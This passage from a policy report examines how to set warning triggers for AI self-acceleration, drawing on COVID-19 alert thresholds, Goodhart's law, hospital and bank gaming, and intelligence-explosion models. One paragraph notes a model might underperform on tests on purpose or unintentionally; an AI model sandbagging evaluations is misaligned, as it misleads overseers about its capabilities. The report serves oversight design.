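| Thresholds updated over time | 86% to 89% | 77% to 83% |
| Calling every state safe | 32% | 59% |

Some thresholds that had been right more than 80% of the time in 2021 did worse in 2022 than calling every state safe. A rule's performance on past data was a poor guide to its performance on new data. Community Levels did better in 2022 than in 2021, probably because CDC's higher thresholds suited the milder omicron variant. They were also relatively better in 2021 at predicting a more severe outcome, more than two deaths per 100,000.

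Hospital admissions show why the fixed thresholds failed. A warning at 5 weekly admissions per 100,000 was over 90% accurate for states in three of the six quarters that Bilinski and colleagues studied. In the middle two quarters of 2022 it was under 50% accurate because, although the admissions data were still sound, the same number of admissions led to fewer deaths.

### Warnings that changed too often

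Community Levels were also unstable. Mokhtar and colleagues applied the rule to data from July 2020 to July 2022 and found that about a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next. Only 30% of counties at the medium level in a given week stayed there for three weeks. Rural counties changed most, as one would expect where a few patients can change the reading.

Some of this instability may come from gaps in the data. Hospitals' bed figures were hidden in about 40% of entries to protect privacy when numbers were small, so the researchers had to fill them in. When they left those entries out, the share of low counties that stayed low for three weeks rose from 63% to 84%, and the share of high counties that stayed high rose from 57% to 82%. Medium counties remained unstable, with only 35% staying medium.

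Lowering the bed threshold for the medium level from 10% to 5% would have improved the three-week figure for medium counties from 30% to 45%, and the researchers expected little loss of accuracy. Requiring several days above or below a threshold, as Germany did, is another remedy, but it delays the response.

### Thresholds that update themselves

The updated thresholds in the 2023 study work in three steps, which Bilinski and colleagues repeat every week. They take the most recent weeks for which deaths are known and estimate how the indicators related to deaths three weeks later. They then apply that relationship to the current readings, which gives each state a probability of high mortality. Finally, they label the state high risk if the probability is above:

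1 / (1 + *w*)

Here *w* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The cut-off is 1/2 if the two are equally bad, 1/3 if a miss is twice as bad, and 2/3 if a miss is half as bad. The rule therefore requires officials to state how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm, which neither the English tiers nor Community Levels required.

The best updated rules were 12 percentage points more accurate than Community Levels for states in 2022, and 6 points more accurate for counties. A version that used only hospital admissions and whether mortality was already high did as well as one that also used cases and occupied beds. Cases, admissions and occupied beds all follow from the same infections, so adding cases and beds to admissions helped little.

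In May 2023, CDC began basing its levels on hospital admissions alone. Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023) found that the new levels agreed well with the old ones, and that admissions lagged only one day behind reported cases, which CDC had included in Community Levels to give early warning. Emergency visits and the share of positive tests led admissions by about four days. CDC had left emergency visits out of the rule because its data covered only 71% of emergency departments, and had dropped positive tests because so many people tested at home.

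Updating has drawbacks, however. Nobody can know in July what reading will trigger a warning in October, which makes planning hard and writing the threshold into law even harder. Bilinski and colleagues also found in simulations that updating gave no advantage when the link between indicators and deaths was stable. When waves were extremely sharp, updated thresholds did worse than fixed ones because there were too few recent readings near the threshold to guide the update. And because the method relies on data about deaths, it can detect a deadlier variant only after people have started to die of it. The researchers describe such metrics as a fire alarm once a surge has begun, and would act on an unusually lethal variant without waiting for them.

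Updating a threshold by a published procedure partly answers the complaint that officials keep changing the rules. Germans had seen official case thresholds of 50 and 35 before parliament settled on 100, and each new number looked like a political choice, which it partly was. If the government had published such a procedure, people could have checked each change against it.

### Austin's hospital trigger

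Austin, Texas, had been using hospital admissions to set its alert stage since the first months of the pandemic. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* explains that case counts rose and fell with the availability of tests, perhaps more than with the spread of the virus. The city therefore changed stages when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 admissions crossed preset thresholds, and the paper reports that Austin was still doing so in May 2021.

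The thresholds came from a model in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020), which simulated how the virus would spread among people of different ages and levels of risk. The researchers then searched for the trigger that would require the fewest days of stay-at-home orders without overwhelming the hospitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trigger of 30 daily admissions leads to 100 days of lockdown, a trigger of 60 leads to 70 days, and a trigger of 90 leads to 50 days. If hospitals stay within capacity at 30 and 60 but are often overwhelmed at 90, the researchers would choose 60.

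This is the most transparent way of setting a threshold among the four systems, because critics can dispute a particular assumption. The later study found, in simulations of Austin and Houston, that short stay-at-home periods should be enough to protect hospitals under plausible scenarios. This is weaker evidence than a test against what later happened.

Austin's leaders also did not have the final say over the restrictions their alert stages triggered. At the end of 2020, with the city at its highest stage, they restricted late-night indoor dining over the New Year holiday. The state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January.

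### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Indicators of AI self-acceleration will probably go out of date at least as fast as COVID-19 indicators did, if only because benchmarks run out of hard tasks. Companies will have to revise their triggers, and late revisions will look suspicious. Anthropic's clarification of its threshold in April 2026 was open to that suspicion because the company was approaching the threshold at the time. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting revision dates in advance and running the old and new versions side by side for two or three quarters.

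Self-updating thresholds would be much harder to copy because they need a steady supply of known outcomes, like the weekly deaths in some 3,000 US counties, and AI self-acceleration provides none. A regulator could train a rule to predict something that happens regularly, such as the capability of a company's next model, but capability is only a proxy for danger. The simulations with sharp waves are also discouraging, since AI capabilities would rise extremely fast in an intelligence explosion.

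Missed COVID-19 warnings led to deaths, but each wave eventually passed and officials could correct the rule before the next one. If AI progress runs away, there might not be a second chance to correct the rule. This is a reason to accept more false alarms than a health agency would, at least for responses that are easy to reverse.

Health officials also had better data than AI companies now provide. About 6,000 US hospitals had to report their COVID-19 figures, and CDC said that coverage was usually above 95% on any given day. AI companies report mostly by choice, and a halt would apply to them, whereas the COVID-19 restrictions would not close the hospitals that reported the figures.

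Austin's modellers wanted to keep hospitals from running out of beds, so they could work backwards from the number of beds to a threshold. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI. The closest may be the amount of AI-generated research that people can still check properly.

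## Which is harder to game, one threshold or many indicators?

Hospitals had little to gain from changing their COVID-19 figures, but an AI company would have a strong incentive to change figures that could halt its own development, and it could shift many of them without lying outright. Whether several numbers are harder to manipulate than one depends on which numbers they are and how the trigger combines them.

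### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern made famous.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

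- **Regressional.** An extreme reading is usually partly luck. If companies' true rates of progress and the errors in measuring them vary equally, a company that measures 0.6 above average is probably only about 0.3 above it.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that held in the observed range fails outside it. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Coding scores might likewise track research ability in weak models but not in strong ones.
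- **Causal.** Someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to deal with, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, because a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Adversarial Goodhart is the biggest problem for triggers. The pressure is usually toward low readings, which help a company avoid restrictions.

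El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing hard on a measure doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the measure and the goal sometimes diverge by very large amounts. A company gaming a trigger would show the weak form if it lowered the reading without changing the danger, and the strong form if it lowered the reading by moving its research agents to a less closely monitored part of the business.

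### What it costs to stay below the line

A company can game a single threshold by holding one number just below its limit. Some dashboards are harder to game because the company would have to hold down several numbers. Take the four signals from the earlier example, and suppose that all of them would fire if the company did nothing. Suppose also that we score how hard it is to push each signal below its warning level, using arbitrary units that cover money, lost research and the risk of getting caught. The staff-reported speedup scores 1, the agents' share of compute 2, the research-task scores 5 and the rate of progress 10.

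| Rule | What the company must suppress | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line on staff-reported speedup | That signal | 1 |
| Bright line on the rate of progress | That signal | 10 |
| All four signals must fire | The cheapest signal | 1 |
| Three of four | The two cheapest | 3 |
| Two of four | The three cheapest | 8 |
| Any one of four | All four | 18 |

The three-of-four rule did very well on error rates, but evading it takes less than a third of the effort needed to evade a bright line on the rate of progress. The any-one rule is the hardest to evade and gives the most false alarms, which is another reason to use it for inquiries and not for halts. The effort estimates for the dashboards may be too high, because one action can lower several signals that share a source.

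A weighted average is even easier to evade, because a low reading can offset high ones. If four equally weighted readings are all 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.6, the company can get below it by lowering just one reading to 0.25, and it will choose whichever is easiest to change. Adding a fifth indicator that is easy to fake would make the average easier to evade, but it could never do the same to a rule that any one indicator can trigger.

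American law schools have gamed an average of this kind, the *U.S. News* ranking, which uses a published formula with fixed weights. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe schools that admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and schools that created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures, though neither tactic improved the teaching.

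The other arguments for a single number concern scrutiny. An auditor with twelve weeks can spend all twelve on one number but only three on each of four. Each extra indicator also needs a definition, and often a weight, that a company can dispute. But a single threshold is hard to game only if its number is hard to fake, and one number can cause just as many disputes, as Anthropic's rewording of its own threshold showed.

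### Four hours in emergency care

England has a long record with one prominent threshold. In the mid-2000s the government began requiring hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge at least 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the standard to 95% in 2010.

Hospital waiting times soon showed *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a line. Many patients left the emergency department in the last few minutes before the four-hour limit. Bevan and Hood, who study public management, also described cruder tactics. In 2003 the government judged hospitals on their performance in a single week, and many brought in extra staff or cancelled operations then. Some also kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit.

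*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the economic theory of such behaviour. When a worker has several tasks, a stronger reward for one draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can therefore be sensible even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Under the four-hour rule, a patient who had waited three hours and fifty minutes could still make a large difference to the hospital's figures, but one who had already waited five hours no longer affected them.

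The target still seems to have helped patients. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated in 2018 that it shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, although it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. They thought the shorter waits probably explained the fall in deaths. A target can therefore distort behaviour and still do a lot of good, provided that some of the effort to meet it goes into the real goal. That often happens with a waiting-time target because treating people sooner is often the easiest way to meet it, whereas an AI company's easiest way to lower a reading may have nothing to do with safety.

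For AI, the theory implies that poor measures should carry mild consequences. A company that faces only an inspection has some reason to present its figures favourably. If its training runs could be halted because of those figures, it has reason to assign whole teams to improving how they look.

### How banks lower a thirteen-part score

The best evidence on gaming a composite score comes from the one regulators use to identify *global systemically important banks*, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. These banks must hold extra capital. The score combines 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories, and fixed thresholds sort the banks into buckets. Moving up a bucket raises a bank's capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

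Most of the indicators record a bank's position at the end of the year, so banks can shrink for a few days in late December and grow again in January. Regulators call this *window dressing*. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied it with quarterly data on 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022. Because activity also slows at year end for other reasons, they compared banks close to a threshold, which had the most to gain from shrinking, with banks further away. The two groups behaved much alike before the requirements took effect in 2016, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year end.

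The researchers estimate that the score caused year-end reductions of about €30 trillion in privately traded derivatives, measured by the face value of the contracts. That is about 5% of the global total and half of the total year-end fall, yet the derivatives indicator makes up only 6.67% of the score. The researchers also found weaker evidence of window dressing in repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as bonds.

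A hypothetical bank shows how such a small component can matter. Each indicator is the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, in hundredths of a per cent. A bank with 6% of the derivatives gets 600 on that indicator, which adds 40 points to its overall score. If its overall score is 134 and the extra requirements begin at 130, it can lower the score to about 129.5 by cutting its derivatives by 12% on the last day of the year, without changing the other twelve indicators.

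Naylor and colleagues also cite an estimate that up to 13 EU banks faced lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end reductions, and that three of them escaped the designation. Because each bank's score depends on its share of the total, a bank that shrinks also raises the scores of banks that don't.

In a joint response, the financial trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA said they did not believe the evidence of window dressing was robust. The evidence on repos leaves room for doubt, but the result for derivatives is harder to dismiss, since an ordinary December slowdown would not explain why banks near a threshold began to behave differently from other banks after 2016.

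Single numbers have been gamed in the same way. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, and EU banks could report its quarter-end value. Their repo volumes fell by about 12.5% in the few days before each quarter ended. Banks in places that required daily averages reduced their repo volumes much less. The number of indicators therefore seems to have mattered less than whether banks knew which day would be measured.

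The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) drew a similar conclusion and proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. A bank that shrinks by 10% on one day lowers its year-end reading by 10%, but lowers an average over 250 working days by only 0.04%. The Committee warned that if only some of the indicators were averaged, banks could window-dress the others instead. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, along with a consultation on the whole scoring method.

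### Would secret weights help?

A regulator could keep part of a formula secret to make it harder for companies to exploit. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason.

Ederer and colleagues worked out when this helps. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier. The employer doesn't know, but wants effort on both. If the employer publishes the weights, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task, and no choice of simple linear contracts gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and pick one at random after the work is done.

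Suppose a regulator gives one of two indicators a weight of 80% and the other 20%, and secretly tosses a coin to decide which gets which. A company that manipulates only one of them affects either 80% or 20% of the score. The average is 50%, the same as if the weights were equal and public. Secrecy therefore works only on a company that dislikes the gamble enough to spread its efforts. A drawback is that people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme does better than a secret one if the worker has no private information, cares too little about risk, or has tasks that don't need balanced effort.

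Random weights also make a dashboard worse for honest companies, because they could not tell in advance whether they were about to trigger a halt. Publishing the rule and randomising the measurement would be better. A regulator could choose at random which week of computing records to inspect or which unpublished research tasks to run, so that companies would know the limit but could not predict what would be checked.

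### How an AI company could shift its readings

Nobody has published evidence that an AI company deliberately lowered a reading to stay below a self-acceleration threshold. But companies make many legitimate choices that affect these readings, and a threat to their business would probably influence some of those choices.

The measured speedup depends on the baseline. Suppose a company's capability index rose by 10 points in one year, 15 in the next and 24 in the latest. The latest gain is 2.4 times the first year's but only 1.6 times the second's. If the rule requires a baseline from before AI contributed significantly, the company can argue that this contribution began late and use the second year as the baseline.

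The company can also delay a release. If 6 of the 24 points come from a model released in January instead of December, the year's rise falls to 18 points and the multiple from 2.4 to 1.8. The missing points will appear in the next year's figure, but if AI is accelerating its own development, a few months might be all the company needs. A regulator can prevent this by counting each model from the day it finishes training, though that requires access to internal models.

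Compute figures depend on how a company labels its work. If agents use 30% of a company's compute for research and the warning level is 25%, reclassifying a fifth of that work as product testing brings the share down to 24%. Some of the relabelling might be accurate, because one run can both test a product and produce training data.

A company can easily shift survey results through the wording and answer options. If staff can choose only "under 2x", "2x to 5x" or "over 5x", the median can rise from 2.1x to 4.9x without leaving its bracket. METR recommended more detailed options, among other changes, for Anthropic's survey. They would help, though a company could still decide whom to ask and when.

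A company that measures the same thing in many ways can publish only the lowest result. Suppose it makes ten honest estimates of its rate of progress, the true figure is 2.0, and each estimate has a typical random error of 0.3. The lowest of the ten will be about 1.5 on average. Publishing only that estimate would mislead the public even though the number is genuine. Dashboards have this weakness when companies can choose what goes in them.

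Test scores depend on the tools, time and computing power a model gets, so a company can lower its model's scores by limiting them. It could also train a model to do badly on particular tests, and a model might underperform without anyone at the company intending it. In either of these last two cases, an inspector should compare the tests with the model's everyday work. If a model fails research tasks in an evaluation but completes similar ones for staff every week, its score is too low.

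### When a company wants a higher reading

Investors give AI companies the opposite incentive, because a company whose models speed up its own research looks likely to pull ahead of its rivals. Salvaggio notes that METR's report on Anthropic appeared shortly before the company's stock market listing, for which it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold came little more than a week before the listing. This weakens the argument that the declaration must be true because it was against the company's interests.

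It doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated. METR had reached a similar figure, though partly from the company's own data. Meeting the threshold also triggered few new restrictions, so the company lost little by declaring it met. If the threshold had required a halt, the company would have had a much stronger incentive to report a low figure.

AI developers have selected favourable results before. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best score about two standard errors too high on average, so selecting the version with the best score is a deliberate form of regressional Goodhart.

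The two incentives can partly offset each other if investors and regulators see the same number, because a company then can't claim 2.5 to one audience and 1.5 to the other. With a dashboard, it could truthfully tell investors about its staff's 12x speedup and the regulator about its modest benchmark scores. A regulator that uses several indicators should therefore require the company to publish them all together.

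### Making manipulation expensive

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some distortion unavoidable, so a realistic aim is to make the drawbacks of manipulation outweigh its benefits. Measurement by outside evaluators probably helps most, provided that they produce their own data. They should test models with the tools that the developer's staff use, and take computing records directly from the systems that produce them.

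Time averages suit signals such as compute shares, which a company can change for a day. But a long average responds slowly. If agents' share of compute jumps from 10% to 40%, a twelve-month average takes six months to reach 25%. A four-week average takes two weeks, and a one-day dip still barely lowers it. To lower it substantially, a company would have to hold back its agents for most of the month, which would slow its research.

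Definitions, including the baseline, the list of models in it and the categories of compute, should stay fixed between scheduled revisions. Fixed benchmarks eventually become too easy, so the regulator also needs *reserve indicators*, which it collects but doesn't use in the trigger. These can replace outdated tests and, until then, expose manipulation. If the official research-task scores stop rising while the reserve scores keep rising, the regulator should find out why. Researchers similarly detected window dressing by comparing banks' year-end figures with those from other quarters.

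Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If avoiding a halt is worth $2 billion to a company and inspectors detect one misreport in five, a fine deters it only if it exceeds $10 billion. If inspectors detect one in two, the fine needs to exceed only $4 billion, so better inspection can substitute for an implausibly large fine. A regulator could also count any falsified reading as a triggered warning. Under a dashboard rule, a company that falsified a reading would then risk causing the halt it was trying to avoid.

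## How can thresholds and weights be set when there has been no intelligence explosion?

Even if every company reported honestly, a regulator would still have to decide which readings should set off a trigger. Bank regulators could check their signals against past crises, but there has never been an intelligence explosion, so nobody can measure a signal's hit rate.

A trigger's false alarm rate can be estimated from safe periods alone, but the record is short. If a trigger has stayed quiet for twelve safe quarters, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 22% per quarter, because a trigger with that rate has a one-in-twenty chance of staying quiet that long. To show with the same confidence that the three-of-four rule gives false alarms in no more than 0.4% of quarters, a regulator would need nearly 200 years of safe quarters without one. The record also has to start again whenever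 a benchmark becomes too easy or a company rewords its survey, and nobody can be sure that the latest quarters were safe.

A regulator who knows only the signals' false alarm rates, and not their hit rates, can make reasonable sense of an alarm but can't tell how reassured to be when no signal fires. Suppose four unrelated signals each have a false alarm rate of 10% and a hit rate somewhere between 30% and 90%, and the chance of danger starts at 5%. If all four fire, the chance rises to between 81% and 99.7%, which is cause for concern either way. If none fires, it falls to somewhere between 1.9% and less than 0.001%.

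### The condition for a software explosion

One substitute for past cases is a model of the feedback loop. The key number in Forethought's model, *r*, is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Length of each doubling | Progress if the first doubling takes a month |
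|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice the last | Three doublings in 7 months, and the fourth only by month 15 |
| 1 | Same as the last | Twelve doublings in a year |
| 2 | 0.71 times the last | No limit to the doublings within 3.4 months, until physical limits slow them |

Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 covers all three rows. Forethought estimates a 30% to 60% chance of a software explosion under these conditions if nobody intervenes.

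Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software with past growth in research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

They tried a second measure, based on OpenAI. Its research compute had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, *r* is about 0.96. In an explosion on fixed hardware, however, only the labour part of research effort would grow. If labour counts for a third, every estimate must be divided by three, and all of them fall below 1. The same data can therefore imply an explosion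 or progress that dies out, depending on how well AI labour can replace experiments.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, under the higher estimates, progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation if *r* stayed at its central values and nothing else got in the way. They add that the estimates could be too high, because compute grew quickly in the years the data cover and some of the progress credited to software may have come from compute. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

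In other models, the condition for an explosion depends on more than *r* for software. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a million researchers are useful only if they can divide the work without repeating it. If the tools for dividing work improve too slowly, progress might speed up once and then hold steady, even with a high *r*. A low *r* for software isn't fully reassuring either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes other research sectors and the money that growth provides for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

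With this much disagreement, no model can justify a particular legal threshold. Models are more useful for deciding what to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which is essentially Forethought's *r*. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research productivity. The third is how many points the index gains when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, about 6.5. Their threshold for the second quantity is therefore 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

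The threshold is very sensitive to the return to research. If the return were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the paper's own estimate of 9%. If it were 0.5, the threshold would be 31%. This comparison is rough because Forethought adjusts for fixed hardware differently, but it shows that the gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold is only weak evidence that the threshold has not been reached.

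The 9% comes from spreading the 4x uplift in Anthropic's staff survey over 16 index points. By November, staff were informally reporting 12x, which would give about 15% over the same 16 points. But they were using stronger models. If those models were 24 points above the starting point, for example, the figure would be only 10%. A dashboard should therefore show the uplift gained per index point between one model and the next, which requires both an uplift survey and a capability index.

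The models also point to some less obvious indicators:

- **How research spending divides among people, experiments and AI labour.** Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so growth rates from 2024 are probably out of date.
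- **Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs.** Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from the limited data of Whitfill and Wu that a software explosion is impossible if they must grow in proportion.
- **How fast the set of tasks that only people can do is shrinking.** In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity eventually depends on the slower of two processes, the growth of effective compute and the shrinking of this set.

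### Nordhaus's tests

A theory can also be tested by its early symptoms. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked what economic statistics should show if information technology were about to make growth accelerate sharply. There were six signs:

- capital easily replaces labour
- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises
- capital grows faster than output
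- information technology makes up more of the capital stock
- official accounts miss more of the growth in productivity

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that productivity growth had been slowing. A commenter on that post counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

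The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps the tests for productivity, capital's share of income and information capital. It drops two others because they are hard to measure. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because theory no longer makes clear whether the ratio should rise or fall. Capital might build up before automation raises output, which would raise the ratio, but each unit of capital should later produce more, which would lower it. The paper adds measures such as interest rates, electricity generation and economic growth.

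The lab sets cut-offs for its indicators without data from a past singularity. For each indicator, it fits a model to data up to 2019 and simulates the readings that could follow if nothing fundamental changed. It counts a reading above 80% of the simulated values as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral.

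One would expect only two or three of the twelve indicators to show any evidence by chance. But several indicators overlap, and the two strong readings, capital's share and the share of software and R&D in business assets, continue upward trends from before 2020. The lab rates them as strong because it compares new readings with the 2010 level and counts a continuing trend as evidence. That choice is defensible, but someone who asked only whether the trend had changed might have rated both neutral. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

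These statistics would be a very late warning of AI self-acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could speed up its own development through narrow skills, such as optimising code, well before it transformed the economy. A regulator could still use the lab's method to set the levels that trigger an inquiry, based on the ordinary variation in a company's own readings. A few years of quarterly data are enough to estimate a level that about one in five safe quarters would exceed, but not a level that only one in a hundred would exceed.

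### Asking experts

Experts could estimate the hit rates that nobody can measure, though their forecasting record is mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported in 2005 that simple extrapolation beat the average expert.

Structured methods for combining expert judgments do better, such as the one developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which risk analysts have used for volcanoes and nuclear safety. Experts give ranges that should contain the answer 90% of the time, including for some questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Experts whose ranges on those questions are accurate and narrow get more weight on the others. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 of these studies in 2017. About 70% of the 320 experts failed a standard test of accuracy, but weighting them by performance usually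 worked better than weighting them equally.

Forecasts about AI have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records gave 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. The following month, in a METR pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with excellent records gave 8%. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that one company's progress had already about doubled. This estimate uses a different measure and describes a smaller change, so it doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, but it came well before 2029.

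A regulator could use Cooke's method by asking experts each quarter to predict, for example, the next model's benchmark scores and the share of research tasks agents will complete. This would identify overconfident experts, but it couldn't show whether someone who predicts benchmarks well can also recognise an intelligence explosion.

### Equal weights and simple rules

A dashboard also needs weights for its indicators, and the data to estimate them don't exist. In a 1979 paper on "improper" linear models, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that this may matter less than one would think. He put several predictors on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. He compared the result with how well weights fitted to past cases by regression predicted new cases.

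The equally weighted score correlated at 0.60 with students' grades, against 0.57 for the score with fitted weights. For faculty ratings of graduate students, it was 0.48 against 0.38. Equal weights did clearly worse on a psychiatric diagnosis, at 0.34 against 0.46, where there were far more cases to fit the weights to. They predicted better than the human judges in all three. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, and with few cases this reduces accuracy more than fitting improves it. Equal weights avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose sensible predictors and know whether a rise or a fall in each is bad.

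Bank regulation provides similar evidence. Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that complex rules work badly under uncertainty. Among large banks in the 2008 crisis, a simple ratio of capital to total assets distinguished the failures from the survivors better than the official ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk. In a 2014 follow-up, Aikman and colleagues found that simple methods could beat complex ones at setting capital requirements, especially when data were limited or extreme losses were common. A short series of yes-or-no questions about a bank's capital and funding also identified failures about as well as regression, and was easier to explain.

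Choosing a single number as an AI trigger is also a choice of weights, because it gives that number a weight of 100% and every other number zero. That would be hard to justify if nobody knows which number is best. Some people would still favor one well-understood number, because every extra indicator adds another guess if nobody can estimate weights, and because the banking studies support a single ratio. But Haldane and Madouros had dozens of bank failures to show them which ratio worked, and there has been no intelligence explosion to provide similar evidence for AI.

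Suppose four signals each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true speedup and with each other. Their equally weighted average then has a correlation of 0.63 with the true speedup, so a regulator should prefer a single signal only if its own correlation is higher than that. If the four signals instead have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average reaches only 0.54, and a single signal slightly better than these four would beat it. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for a dashboard of AI indicators, provided that they apply to separate sources and not to every benchmark.

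Even with equal weights, the regulator still has to choose a cut-off. For an inquiry, it can decide how many needless inquiries are tolerable and set the level using data from past safe quarters. A halt needs a very low false alarm rate, which the record is too short to establish, so its level has to rest on a judgement of how fast AI could improve before safety testing and security fell behind.

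### Practising on past changes of pace

AI progress has sped up before, so a designer can test a proposed trigger on data from those periods. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Reasoning models, which people invented, explain at least part of this speedup. A good trigger for AI self-acceleration should have detected the faster progress and perhaps started an inquiry, but it should not have ordered a halt. The jump in Anthropic's index in April 2026, which the company attributed mostly to human research, provides a second test. Anthropic's progress later in 2026 is the best available test of whether a trigger fires when AI probably did cause much of the speedup.

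These cases can reveal practical faults, such as a reading that arrives six months late, but they are much weaker evidence of accuracy. A trigger that detected all three could still have a true hit rate as low as 37%, by the same one-in-twenty standard as before. None of the three was an intelligence explosion, and anyone who designs a trigger now already knows what happened in each. A fairer test would be to write down the rule, keep it fixed and see how it performs on the next change.

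### Why new data may not settle the argument

More data would help, but Toner and colleagues show how experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, the person expecting fast progress would see AI speeding up its own development. The person expecting slow progress could reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so AI was only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

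Both can go on like this for years, because each has an explanation for whatever happens. One remedy is to ask them in advance what would change their minds. Toner and colleagues describe four views of automation, and the last column here gives invented examples of readings that their supporters might accept as evidence against them:

| View | Expectation | Possible evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
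| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research and overcomes each bottleneck | Agents do 95% of research tasks for a year, but progress is no faster |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but the gains shrink | Software doublings keep getting shorter while compute stays fixed |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole process | Agents set research directions for six months and match people's results |
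| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | A year of fast progress passes without any new task for people |

Some of these readings might arrive too late to be useful, so running experiments now would be better. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much software progress depends on compute. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

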